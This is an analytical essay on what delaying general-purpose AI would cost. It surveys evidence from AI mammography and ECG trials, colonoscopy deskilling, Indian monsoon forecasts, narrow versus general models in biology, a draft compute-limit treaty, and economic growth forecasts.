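Radiologists with AI found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings, as ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) also reports. At 50 readings an hour, this saved about 970 hours, roughly half a year of one radiologist's work. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared, was the same in both groups, so finding the extra cancers did not cause many more false alarms.

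Finding more cancers helps only if some of them would otherwise have done harm. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, therefore counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear mammogram and before the next one is due. These tend to be more dangerous. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* reports a 12% reduction in interval cancers, but the margin of error ran from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The researchers showed, as they had set out to, that AI was not more than 20% worse, but they have not shown that it prevents interval cancers.

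The women screened with AI had 76 more cancers found at screening but only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Most of the other 65 or so would probably have been found at a later screening, and finding them early may make treatment easier and more successful. Some might never have caused any harm, in which case the women had surgery or radiotherapy they didn't need. Later screening rounds in both groups should show how many were of each kind. The AI group also had fewer large and aggressive interval cancers, but the numbers are small and the researchers did not test whether the difference was due to chance.

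The German PRAIM study was larger but had a weaker design, because its 119 radiologists chose when to use AI. It followed 463,094 women at 12 screening sites. Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, and they called slightly fewer women back for further tests when they used AI. If a radiologist judged a mammogram normal but the AI rated it highly suspicious, the software showed a warning, and these warnings led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Radiologists may have used AI more on some kinds of mammogram than others, which could have skewed the comparison. The study adjusted for this bias, but only random assignment could rule it out.

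The German programme screens nearly three million women a year. If AI helps doctors find one more cancer per 1,000 women, they would find about 3,000 more a year by using it across the whole programme. A one-year delay in its use would mean that doctors found roughly that many cancers later or not at all. Nobody yet knows how many women would die as a result.

### From detection to survival

An earlier generation of software shows that such tools don't always help. The FDA approved the first computer program for spotting breast cancer on mammograms in 1998, and within about 15 years American clinics were using such programs on most mammograms. In 2015 Constance Lehman and colleagues compared more than 600,000 mammograms and found that radiologists were no more accurate with the software than without it. The software had cost Americans about $400 million a year. Today's AI is much better,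 and the MASAI trial provides far stronger evidence for it than there was for the older programs when clinics adopted them.

A few researchers have measured deaths directly. In Taiwan, Chin-Sheng Lin and colleagues used AI to read electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity, and to warn doctors when a hospital patient was at high risk of dying. The doctors could then examine the patient sooner or move them to intensive care. In a randomised trial with 15,965 patients, 3.6% died within 90 days when doctors received the warnings and 4.3% when they didn't, a difference of about one death for every 140 patients.

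This is some of the best evidence that narrow AI saves lives, because the trial measured deaths instead of something that might lead to fewer deaths. But it took place in a single hospital system, and the margin of error only just excluded no effect. Other hospitals may respond less well to warnings, or may already notice quickly when patients are getting worse.

### Whether doctors lose skill

Doctors who rely on AI may become worse at working without it. The best-known evidence comes from four Polish clinics that introduced AI for colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks inside the bowel with a camera and removes growths that could turn into cancer. In randomised trials, doctors find more of these growths when they use AI. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI at the four clinics before and after its introduction. Doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4%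 of patients in the three months before, and in 22.4% in the three months after.

In earlier American data, each percentage-point drop in this measure was associated with about 3% more cancers after a colonoscopy. If that relationship applies here, a six-point drop would mean about a fifth more of these cancers.

The fall may have had other causes. The clinics did 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, so the doctors may have been hurried or tired. Even with AI, they found growths in only 25.3% of patients, a smaller share than they had found before they started using it. This suggests the patients or the working conditions had changed as well. Three months is also a short time for experienced doctors to lose so much skill. The study is a good reason to run a randomised trial, but it doesn't establish that using AI caused the fall.

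There is stronger evidence that doctors trust AI too much while they are using it. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms using suggestions from what they believed was an AI system, and deliberately made some of the suggestions wrong. Inexperienced radiologists were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. The accuracy of very experienced radiologists fell from 82% to 46%. In MASAI, radiologists still did better with AI overall, because its useful suggestions outweighed the misleading ones.

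Doctors' loss of skill would matter most if hospitals suddenly lost their AI tools, though a pause would not take the tools away. Hospitals could protect themselves by having doctors do some of their work without AI, but the doctors would then miss a few cancers that the AI would have caught.

### Monsoon forecasts for Indian farmers

Outside medicine, one of the most promising uses of narrow AI is weather forecasting. Many Indian farmers depend on the monsoon, and if they plant just before a dry spell, they can lose their seed. Fiona Burlig and colleagues tested the value of a good forecast in 250 villages in Telangana by giving one to farmers in a randomly chosen subset. Farmers planted less land when they learned that the rains would come later than they had expected, and those who received good news spent more on their crops.

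That forecast did not come from an AI weather model, but such models make long-range forecasts much cheaper because, once trained, they need far less computing power than traditional simulations. In 2025 India's agriculture ministry combined two of them with historical rainfall records and texted forecasts of the monsoon's arrival to about 38 million farmers. The monsoon stalled for about three weeks that year, and the forecasts had predicted the pause.

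In telephone surveys in two states, between 31% and 52% of farmers said they had changed their plans, mostly about when to prepare their land or sow. The surveys didn't measure whether these farmers earned more, and farmers may have exaggerated how much they used a government service when a government call centre asked about it. Still, a text message costs almost nothing to send, so the programme could be worthwhile even if it saved each farmer only a few rupees on average.

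## Whether medical and scientific benefits need general-purpose AI

If narrow tools could deliver most of the health benefits people hope to get from AI, the world could slow general-purpose AI without losing many lives. Some people who want a slower pace believe this, including two researchers with personal reasons to want a cure for cancer. Others think only general-purpose AI can speed up medicine as a whole.

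### The case for tools that already exist

Emilia Javorsky is a physician at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence. Her father died of oesophageal cancer. When he fell ill in 2011, about 20% of patients survived for five years. *How AI Can, and Can't, Cure Cancer* (Javorsky, 2026) reports that the figure was 21.9% when she looked it up again 14 years later.

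In the Center for Humane Technology interview *Why Superintelligence Won't Cure Cancer*, Javorsky argues that a shortage of intelligence is not the main obstacle to better treatment. By some estimates, medical knowledge took 50 years to double in the 1950s and only 73 days by 2020, yet the number of cures has not grown in the same way. She says medicine is short of laboratories for its scientists, patients for trials, and good data. The AI that helps today is mostly models that scientists build from carefully chosen data to solve one problem, such as AlphaFold, which was trained on the public archive of protein structures. Javorsky would therefore spend more on such tools and on datasets like UK Biobank, which has followed 500,000 people for about 20 years.

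Some of Javorsky's evidence is weak. Scientists can publish twice as many papers without understanding disease twice as well, so the growth of medical knowledge is poor evidence of what more intelligence could do. American regulators also approved about 50 new drugs a year in the early 2020s, roughly twice as many as in the 2000s. Javorsky contrasts the US National Cancer Institute's $7.2 billion budget with the $540 billion she expects investors to put into building superintelligence in 2026. Her comparison leaves out drug companies' research spending, and investors who gave up on AI would not necessarily invest in cancer drugs instead.

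Emma Pierson, a Berkeley computer scientist whom Amodei once mentored, carries a mutation that gives her a high risk of several cancers, and surgeons recently removed her ovaries. In The Atlantic's *I'd Rather Risk Cancer Than See AI Move This Fast*, she nevertheless hopes for delays in AI. She argues that AI does best where it can produce unlimited data, experiment freely and see exactly what happened, as in chess, mathematics and programming. But data on cancer come slowly from laboratories and trials, and researchers cannot experiment freely on patients. She also calls existing systems' intelligence "formidable and underused".

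Some of the existing systems Pierson has in mind are general-purpose. Her students used to write code to analyse medical data, and now they describe what they want in plain English and a chatbot writes the code. Javorsky wants AI to take over much of the administrative work that she says wastes 30 to 40% of American health spending, and language models are well suited to that too. Their arguments address whether medicine needs more capable models soon, which pacing or a pause would delay, but they don't show that medicine can do without general-purpose AI.

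### Barnett's case for general agents

Matthew Barnett, who compared pausing AI to pausing electricity, expects AlphaFold to do much less for human health than general-purpose agents that can replace workers in many jobs. Medical progress depends on other industries. Even if governments had spent far more on medical research in 1925, hospitals would not have had MRI scanners, because the scanners' magnets need liquid helium, which nobody could yet produce on a large scale. He predicts that better medical AI alone would not cure cancer or prevent Alzheimer's disease.

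The MRI example is a good argument that medicine needs broad progress, but people made that progress without AI. Barnett's argument is strongest for people who want medicine to advance much faster than it ever has, such as Amodei, who hopes that AI will compress a century of medical progress into a decade. For that to happen, the companies that make instruments, chemicals and factory equipment would have to speed up too, and building a separate narrow tool for every job in those companies would take engineers years. For more modest gains, such as earlier diagnosis or fewer toxic drugs in trials, narrow tools may be enough.

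People who talk about AI curing cancer often have different things in mind. Demsas (2026), in *Do we need to build God to cure cancer?*, distinguishes the hopes of three AI executives:

- Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind means tools like AlphaFold that speed up drug discovery.
- Greg Brockman of OpenAI told the story of a man who used ChatGPT to find the scientists, machines and techniques for a personalised vaccine for his dog's cancer.
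- Amodei means a model that trains better models until one of them is capable enough to solve the problem.

Slowing frontier AI would not affect most of Hassabis's tools, and the dog owner in Brockman's example could keep using ChatGPT. But it would directly delay what Amodei hopes for.

Barnett also believes that the abilities that make general agents useful make them dangerous. An agent that can plan, write software and carry out long projects by itself could speed up research in almost any field, but it could also break into computers or escape control. He thinks developers can't remove the danger without making the agents less useful.

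Anthropic's release of its model Fable 5 in 2026, which Pierson describes, lends this some support. Anthropic feared that criminals would use the model to develop biological weapons, so it stopped the model from answering most basic questions about biology. This made Fable 5 less useful to cancer researchers than weaker models Anthropic had released earlier. The company called the restriction temporary, and a developer could reduce the loss by giving vetted scientists fuller access. How much a model's usefulness and danger overlap depends partly on how well developers can control who uses it and for what.

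A commenter on Planned Obsolescence's *The costs of caution*, an essay about what people lose by delaying AI, suggests as a compromise that the world could keep developing AI and still cure cancer without building systems that match humans at everything. This would work only if narrow AI can keep improving when frontier AI development slows.

### What narrow tools took from general research

Narrow tools rely heavily on research that had nothing to do with medicine. AlphaFold 2 uses a version of the transformer, a type of neural network that Google researchers introduced in 2017 for translating between languages and that now underlies nearly all chatbots. DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 on chips that Google had designed for its own AI services. Most programs that read mammograms are based on networks built to recognise objects in photographs, and they often run on chips first developed for video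 games. Medical AI companies also hire from the same pool of engineers as chatbot companies.

AlphaFold did not need a large language model, however. Version 2 won the protein-structure prediction contest two years before ChatGPT appeared. DeepMind trained it in about 11 days on 128 processor cores, using roughly 3 × 10²¹ arithmetic operations, about a hundredth of what OpenAI used to train GPT-3, its 2020 language model. AlphaFold depended most on the archive of known protein structures, which came from biologists.

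A general invention can reduce the computation needed to train all kinds of AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the transformer cut the number of operations needed to reach a given performance by a factor of 7.2. Other improvements in methods cut it by a factor of about three each year, so the transformer equalled nearly two years of ordinary progress (log 7.2 / log 3 ≈ 1.8). If a slowdown delayed the next such invention by a year, the makers of narrow tools would also get it a year later.

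How much they would lose depends on what limits them. A hospital with 5,000 scans of a rare tumour gains little from cheaper training, because it mainly needs more scans. But a better method could help by learning more from each scan. Gary Marcus, a critic of the AI industry, agrees with much of Javorsky's essay in *F Cancer* but thinks she underrates the need for better algorithms.

Frontier companies also take resources from narrow AI by bidding up the price of chips and the pay of engineers. Javorsky says that biotechnology's share of funding is at its lowest in 20 years. Higher interest rates have also hurt biotechnology, so the AI boom is probably only part of the cause. A slowdown at the frontier could make chips and staff cheaper for everyone else, but it could also delay some useful inventions. Nobody has a good estimate of which effect would be larger.

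### General models as scientists

General-purpose models have had their greatest success in mathematics. In 2024 Google DeepMind used two specialised systems to reach the silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. A year later, a version of its general-purpose model Gemini reached the gold-medal standard. The host of Javorsky's interview with the Center for Humane Technology noted that AI has since solved some of the mathematician Paul Erdős's problems that had been unsolved for decades.

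In mathematics, general models have overtaken specialised ones, and slowing them would delay discoveries that narrow AI has not made. These results don't contradict Javorsky or Pierson, who both expect AI to do well in mathematics. The journalist Kelsey Piper similarly argued in her debate with Demsas that language models are good at tasks with answers that someone can verify, while curing cancer involves many tasks without such answers. A computer can check a formal proof quickly, but doctors may need to follow patients for years to learn whether a drug prolongs their lives.

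In biology, the most ambitious attempt so far is a search for new enzymes, the proteins that speed up chemical reactions in cells. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that its general-purpose model, Claude, had found a new enzyme system "with only high-level direction from our scientists" (*Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats*, 2026). CRISPR is a bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a tool for editing genes. About 950 copies of Claude searched a huge DNA database for 21 hours (Bassi, *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System*, 2026). People did all the laboratory work, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026), and nobody yet knows what the enzymes do.

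The biologist Mario Rodríguez Mestre soon disputed the credit. Anadolu Agency's *Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemini 4 yıldır çalışan biyolog* (2026) reports that he had studied the system at the University of Copenhagen for four years, and that his team had often used Claude and given it important findings. Anthropic answered that it does not train Claude on users' conversations and that its biologists can't read them, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). Mestre did not accuse the company of deliberate copying. Hunt's *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026) reports that he thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested.

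Even on Anthropic's account, this case is weak evidence that biology needs general-purpose AI, because a human team had already found much the same thing. It is better evidence that general models can make such searches faster and cheaper. Getting from a search to a treatment can also take decades. Japanese scientists noticed CRISPR's repeating DNA in 1987, and regulators approved the first medicine based on CRISPR in 2023.

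### Designing proteins with general and specialised models

Many modern drugs are proteins that attach tightly to a target in the body. Biologists call these proteins binders, and designing one has traditionally taken months. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that two versions of Claude had designed binders with little human help. Outside companies made and tested the proteins, as The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* explains.

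Claude produced 1,320 protein designs, and 354 of them (27%) attached to their targets. Anthropic says that 10 to 15% of designs typically succeed. Claude found at least one binder for 14 of the 15 targets, according to Enterprise DNA (2026). eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests* reports that 40% of Claude's designs for one target succeeded, compared with 3.7% for entrants in an earlier competition. Those entrants may have been less skilled than professional protein engineers, and may have had older software. A fairer test would give experts the same targets, tools and budget.

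The general model, Claude, used specialised ones here rather than replacing them. It ran an existing set of scientific programs, chose among their outputs and decided what to try next. It would probably have done much worse without those programs. Human experts could have run them themselves, though more slowly and perhaps with fewer successes. Anthropic sells this combination as Claude Science, which connects Claude to the models, data and software that a laboratory already uses. In Fortune's *Anthropic announces partnerships with Allen Institute and Howard Hughes Medical Institute* (2026), Jonah Cool of Anthropic contrasts AlphaFold with AI that helps scientists throughout their daily work.

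Narrow models have done better than general-purpose language models on some clinical tasks. *ClinicalBench* (Canyu Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared 22 language models with 11 older kinds of statistical model at predicting from hospital records how long patients would stay, whether they would die and whether they would be readmitted. The older models did better and cost almost nothing to run. Language models have improved greatly since then, so the ranking may have changed. But a hospital that only wants to predict readmissions has little reason to wait for a better language model.

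General models may also need expert knowledge that nobody has written down. Anthropic describes a project on diagnosing rare diseases in which Claude at first worked very differently from a doctor. The researchers interviewed an expert, recorded each step of their method and taught it to Claude, which then performed well. They did this without waiting for a more capable model, which supports Pierson's view that people have yet to make full use of the models they have.

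### What an exemption for narrow AI would have to define

Because Amodei's version of pacing concerns only the few most capable general models, it doesn't need a precise definition of narrow AI, but a broad ban that spares medical AI does. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute shows how difficult such a definition is to write. They propose that the United States and China lead a worldwide halt to progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, while people keep using existing AI.

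The draft mainly limits the number of operations a developer may use to train a model. Below 10²² operations, anyone may train any model. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, developers must show their code and data to American and Chinese inspectors, and either side can refuse permission. Above 10²⁴, training is illegal unless the agreement's technical body grants an exemption. The table applies these limits to five models, as if someone wanted to retrain them from scratch. The figures are estimates.

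| Model | Purpose | Training operations | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | protein shapes | 3 × 10²¹ | free |
| AlphaFold 3 | how proteins attach to drugs and DNA | 4 × 10²² | needs permission |
| ESM3 | designing proteins | 1 × 10²⁴ | illegal without an exemption |
| Evo 2 | reading and writing DNA | 2 × 10²⁴ | illegal without an exemption |
| DeepSeek-R1 | general-purpose | 4 × 10²⁴ | illegal without an exemption |

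The limit on operations therefore separates small models from large ones rather than narrow models from general ones. Evo 2, trained on DNA from a vast range of species, can't hold a conversation, yet its developers used about half as much computing as DeepSeek did for R1. Scher and colleagues would let their technical body exempt medical technology, self-driving cars and other activities it considers safe, even above 10²⁴ operations. However, either the United States or China could veto an exemption, so a cancer model could become a bargaining chip in an unrelated dispute.

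The draft also restricts research into better methods for training general-purpose AI and the design of faster or more efficient AI chips. It permits and encourages work on specific applications, including diagnosis, drug discovery and materials science, but narrow tools run on the same chips, so their running costs would fall more slowly. Scher and colleagues admit that their definition of AI may be too broad and should be refined to clearly exclude spellcheckers and image recognition.

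Researchers can't always tell in advance whether a method will turn out to be general-purpose. The inventors of the transformer were working on translation, a specific application. Under the draft, a biologist who found a far more efficient way to learn from DNA might discover that the method also worked for language, and would then have to report it and keep it secret. A special office would rule on doubtful cases. Strict rulings might lead scientists to avoid promising methods for fear of breaking the law, while lenient ones could let companies develop general methods and call them medical research.

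Agents for scientific research are even harder to classify. The draft lists "scientific discovery" among the permitted applications, but an agent that can carry out a whole research project has to read, plan, write programs and correct its mistakes. These are the general abilities that the draft is meant to limit, as one would expect from Barnett's argument. A company could still adapt an existing general model to biology, but the extra training could use no more than 10²³ operations, about a thirtieth of what DeepSeek used for its V3 model.

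A narrow model can also be dangerous. One that designs useful proteins might also help someone design a toxin. The draft's exemptions are for systems that stay far from superintelligence, so governments would need separate rules against biological weapons. Those rules might delay some medical research even if they didn't slow the development of chatbots.

The draft's promise to leave existing models in use is also less secure than it was in 2025. Scher and colleagues judged that the models of that time could do little to advance AI research on their own. They warned that once models could automate much of that research, governments would have to control how people use them as well as how companies train them. AI now does a growing share of the research at leading companies. Under an agreement signed today, governments might therefore have to monitor scientists who use existing general models,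 or cut off their access to the most capable ones.

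## How large the benefits still to come could be

A year's delay matters far more if AI will raise incomes by 30% than if it will raise them by 1%. Economists have published forecasts across that range and beyond it. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* attributes the differences to disagreement over three questions: whether AI will keep failing at some simple tasks while it excels at hard ones, how much institutions will slow its use, and whether it can automate innovation itself.

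### Multiplying tasks by savings

Many of the lower forecasts come from a single multiplication. If AI makes some tasks cheaper, the economy gains roughly in proportion to what those tasks cost:

productivity gain = share of tasks AI can help with × share of those worth automating × saving on each × labour's share of costs.

The Nobel-winning economist Daron Acemoglu used this formula in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025). He assumed that AI could help with 20% of tasks, and that within ten years firms would find it profitable to use in 23% of those, or 4.6% of all tasks. If AI cut labour costs in those tasks by 27%, it would raise total factor productivity by about 0.7% over the decade. Acemoglu thought this might be too high, because the early trials had tested tasks that are easy to learn. Allowing for harder tasks reduced his estimate to 0.53%.

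Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used different numbers in the same formula that year and got a result ten times as large. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares their inputs.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI can help with | 20% | 60% |
| Share of those worth automating | 23% | 50% |
| Saving on each | 27% | 40% |
| Labour's share of costs | 53.5% | 57% |
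| Productivity gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% |

None of Aghion and Bunel's inputs is more than three times Acemoglu's, but the differences multiply. Acemoglu's inputs are also becoming dated. His 27% is an average from two trials of early chatbots, and his 23% comes from a study of computer vision.

His forecast has hardly changed since. In June 2026 he expected AI to raise productivity by about 0.55% and GDP by 1 to 1.5% over the next decade (Lichtenberg 2026, *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the 'brainless' AI discourse*). Yet if Furman is right that AI has already added half a percentage point to American productivity, a third to a half of that GDP gain has arrived within four years of ChatGPT's release. Acemoglu accepts that AI close to human ability at everything would bring far larger gains, but he doubts that such AI is near.

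Most other forecasts that Cunningham collected fall between these two or somewhat above them. Economists at the International Monetary Fund applied Acemoglu's method to Europe and expected a gain of about 1% over five years. They also estimated that European rules on professions, AI safety and privacy could remove over 30% of that gain, if the rules halved AI's usefulness in the work they cover. His method leaves out new products and faster research, the benefits that optimists care about most.

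### How one slow task limits output

Suppose a doctor spends half an hour examining each patient and half an hour on paperwork, and so sees eight patients in an eight-hour day. If AI makes the paperwork ten times faster, each patient takes 33 minutes and the doctor can see 14 or 15. If the paperwork took no time, the doctor could see 16. Seeing more than that would require faster examinations.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, apply this reasoning to the whole economy. They ask what would happen if machines could do some tasks in unlimited amounts while everything else stayed the same. If those tasks now account for a share *s* of GDP, then

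new GDP / old GDP = (1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ)),

where σ is the elasticity of substitution, this time between tasks. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3.

| Tasks that machines do without limit | Gain if σ = 0.3 | Gain if σ = 0.5 | Gain if σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of GDP) | 0.9% | 2% | 6% |
| All cognitive work (a third of GDP) | 19% | 50% | 238% |

The low figures depend partly on the assumption that everyone else's output stays fixed. If the displaced office workers moved into the remaining human jobs and did them as well as the people already there, they would double the output of those tasks. The gain from automating cognitive work at σ = 0.3 would then be about 48% instead of 19%. Many of the displaced workers would need years of retraining first.

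Jones and Tonetti also simulate an economy in which machines take over more tasks each year and help to find new ideas. In one version, machines keep improving relative to people at the rate they have across American business, 3.6 percentage points a year. Growth rises only to 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% above their old trend. In the other version, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, 9.5 points a year. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Incomes become infinite before 2060 unless people must always do some essential tasks. Infinite income is impossible, but the result shows how much growth depends on the last few tasks that machines can't do.

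The same paper contains strong evidence against a permanent stop to automation. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if American businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, they would have lost at least 87% of their productivity growth up to 2023. Better machines for the tasks already automated would have run into the same limit as the doctor's paperwork. However, they relied on ChatGPT to estimate which tasks firms had automated and when. If the true pace was half of ChatGPT's estimate, the minimum advantage of machines over people falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1.

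*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) objects that the model leaves out what is new about AI. In the model, new ideas help with all tasks according to a fixed pattern, but companies have a strong incentive to aim their research at whichever task is holding them up. The model also treats AI as ordinary machinery, although software agents are becoming more like additional workers.

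### Three scenarios for 2030

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) uses three scenarios to work out what different assumptions would mean for the American economy by 2030. Anthropic's research institute published it, and Charles Jones is an author of this paper too. The scenarios are not predictions, and the paper gives no probabilities for them.

| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
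|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all tasks done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on those tasks | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the previous year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Total pay compared with no AI | +0.6% | +1.4% | +0.5% |

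Without AI, GDP would grow by 2% a year and unemployment would be 3.8%. Cognitive workers, meaning managers, professionals, and sales and office staff, hold about 62% of jobs.

By the paper's estimates, AI was useful for about 14% of tasks in mid-2026, and people used it for a tenth of that work, or 1.4% of all tasks. The extreme scenario requires that 1.4% share to grow twentyfold in three and a half years, and the modest one requires it to triple. The scenarios hardly differ before the end of 2027, so the small gains so far are consistent with all three.

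In the extreme scenario, GDP is a third higher but total pay has barely changed, because almost all the extra income goes to the owners of capital. Wages in cognitive jobs are 11.5% lower than they would have been, and wages in other jobs, such as construction, are 34% higher. A transfer of about 9% of GDP could protect cognitive workers' incomes and still leave everyone else better off. Korinek and colleagues note that governments have never made transfers of that size in response to a new technology.

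Faster research adds well under 1% to labour productivity, even in the extreme scenario, because laboratories still depend on physical work and new ideas take longer than four years to build up. The model also leaves out robots and some of the ways automation and research speed each other up, so its estimate of this effect is meant as a lower bound. The extreme scenario's overall gain could be anywhere from 21% to 43%, depending on how quickly companies can add data centres and other equipment.

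### The case for explosive growth

Researchers at Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, have built a model called GATE in which growth accelerates far more. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that world output may grow by more than 20% a year once AI can do 30% of all tasks, and by more than 30% once it can do 50 to 70%. They then made the model less favourable to AI by assuming that investors were unsure how much AI would ever automate, developers earned only part of the value of their research, and displaced workers could not move to other tasks. Output still grew by 12% a year when AI could do 40% of tasks.

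The crucial assumption is that companies can multiply AI workers. A person takes about twenty years to raise and educate, while a company can add AI workers by buying more chips. If AI workers can replace people, the extra output pays for more chips, and the AI workers running on those chips produce still more output. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) add that a larger workforce also finds more ideas, so doubling both workers and machines more than doubles output.

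GATE also includes bottlenecks. Its standard setting is equivalent to an elasticity of about 0.6, compared with 0.5 in the scenarios for 2030 and 0.3 in Jones and Tonetti's model. Potlogea and Ho say that much tighter bottlenecks usually don't prevent a large acceleration. Growth can also explode in Jones and Tonetti's model once machines do everything. The two sides disagree mainly about how soon AI workers could take over the slow tasks, and whether some of those tasks will always need people.

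GATE fits the present badly. With its standard settings, the world economy grows by 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho call extremely unlikely. It also implies that the world should have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, fifty times the $500 billion planned for OpenAI's Stargate data centres. Potlogea and Ho can't fully explain the gap. The model treats a task as automated once AI can do it, even if no firm uses AI for it yet. They conclude that nobody should be confident that explosive growth will happen or that it won't.

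A rapid rise in AI's abilities might not produce such growth. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, think an explosion in abilities is already happening, but consider growth above 10% a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. It would require fast automation across the whole economy, and people would have to keep spending on what machines produce. If they spent more on land or on care from other people, slower growth in those parts of the economy would hold back total growth. Firms would also need buyers for all the extra output, AI would have to speed up research, and AI-driven cyberattacks would have to leave most of the gain intact. Moll and Imas suggest 4 to 5% a year as a more reasonable baseline, which would double incomes in about 15 years. They have bet that American growth per person will stay below 15% in every year through 2033.

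### A century of medicine in ten years

National income leaves out much of what people hope AI will do for health. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei predicted that AI would compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10. The results he imagined include eliminating most cancers and preventing or treating nearly all infectious and inherited diseases, according to Asimov Press' *Levers for Biological Progress*. He expected the faster progress to begin only "after powerful AI is developed" (quoted in *Dario Amodei on powerful AI*, 2024).

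He argued that a tiny number of scientists make most of the great discoveries, and that the same people often make several. This suggests that skill matters more than luck, so millions of highly skilled AI researchers could discover much more. But he did not think intelligence could remove every limit, and he was very sceptical that a century of progress could fit into a single year.

Amodei's prediction amounts to medicine progressing ten times faster. If he is right, a one-year delay would mean that medicine makes one year of ordinary progress during that year instead of ten. For as long as the rapid progress lasted, patients' treatments would be nine years of ordinary progress behind what they would otherwise have been. Medicine would complete the century of progress about 11 months late.

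Critics reply that much of the necessary data doesn't exist. Transformer points out that cancer is more than 200 different diseases, and that nobody has an equivalent for it of the protein archive used to train AlphaFold. Measuring what is inside a tumour cell kills it, so researchers can't watch the same cell evolve. Old laboratory records are often incomplete or stored on obsolete disks. Companies are now running experiments specifically to produce data for AI, sometimes with robots that test hundreds of tissue samples at once, though robots are still far from being able to handle live mice.

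The speed of biological processes sets another limit. A researcher who wants to know whether a drug lengthens the lives of monkeys has to wait for the monkeys to age. Showing that a cancer treatment keeps patients in remission for five years takes at least five years. Amodei expects AI to produce drugs that work so well that regulators should approve them faster. The scientist Ruxandra Teslo answers that making a drug more likely to work doesn't make it quicker to prove that it does. A trial of a very effective drug needs far fewer patients, because a large difference is easier to detect, but researchers still have to follow those patients for five years to show five-year remission.

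| Step | What AI could shorten | What would still take time |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding a disease | choosing experiments, analysing the results | growing cells and animals, following patients as they age |
| Designing a drug | proposing molecules, predicting which will fail | making them and testing them in animals |
| Testing it in people | picking better candidates, finding earlier signs that a drug works | recruiting patients, waiting to see who relapses or dies |

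Earlier signs of whether a treatment works could save the most time. If a blood test reliably predicted survival, a trial could end after months instead of years. AI could help find such tests, but researchers would first have to check them against trials that take as long as today's.

Long trials do not by themselves rule out a tenfold speed-up. A six-year wait postpones the first new drugs but does not limit how many can be in trials at once. If AI sent ten times as many good drugs into trials, ten times as many could come out six years later, given enough patients and clinics. Long trials slow progress more when each discovery depends on the previous one. Researchers who need the result of one five-year trial to design the next can finish only two in a decade, however intelligent their AI is. Amodei's prediction is therefore more plausible for diseases that scientists already understand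 fairly well than for Alzheimer's disease or ageing, where they may need several rounds of long experiments.

### Subtracting the climate damage

Some of AI's benefits will come with more pollution. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (Ye, Tol and Wang, 2026) adds AI to DICE, a standard model of the economy and the climate. In the resulting model, AI increases greenhouse gas emissions through data centres and a larger economy, but also reduces emissions by making other activities more efficient. It also limits the harm from warming through better forecasts and other adaptation.

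Ye and colleagues compared two scenarios, one in which AI helps growth about as much as earlier information technology did and one in which it starts a new industrial revolution. Without AI, growth in world income per person would slow to 1.8% a year by 2100.

| | AI like earlier information technology | AI like an industrial revolution |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of income per person in 2100 | 2.1% | 4.1% |
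| Extra warming by 2100 | 0.1°C | 0.8°C |
| Share of AI's economic gains lost with weak climate policy | about a fifth | about a quarter |
| Share lost with the best carbon tax | 3.6% | 1.1% |

The weak policy is a carbon price that starts at $6 a tonne in 2020 and rises to about $43 by 2100. A world made several times richer by AI would probably spend more than that on cutting emissions, so the estimate of a quarter is likely to be too high. Delaying AI would postpone the gains as well as the damage, while a carbon tax would prevent most of the damage and keep the gains.

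### What one year would cost under three forecasts

The delay formula becomes very simple if AI brings the same benefit *b* every year from some date onwards. The total value *V* is then b/r, and a one-year delay costs

(1 − e^(−r)) × b/r,

which is 0.985*b* at a discount rate of 3%. Even at 7% it is 0.97*b*. A year's delay therefore costs about one year's benefit, and the choice of discount rate hardly matters.

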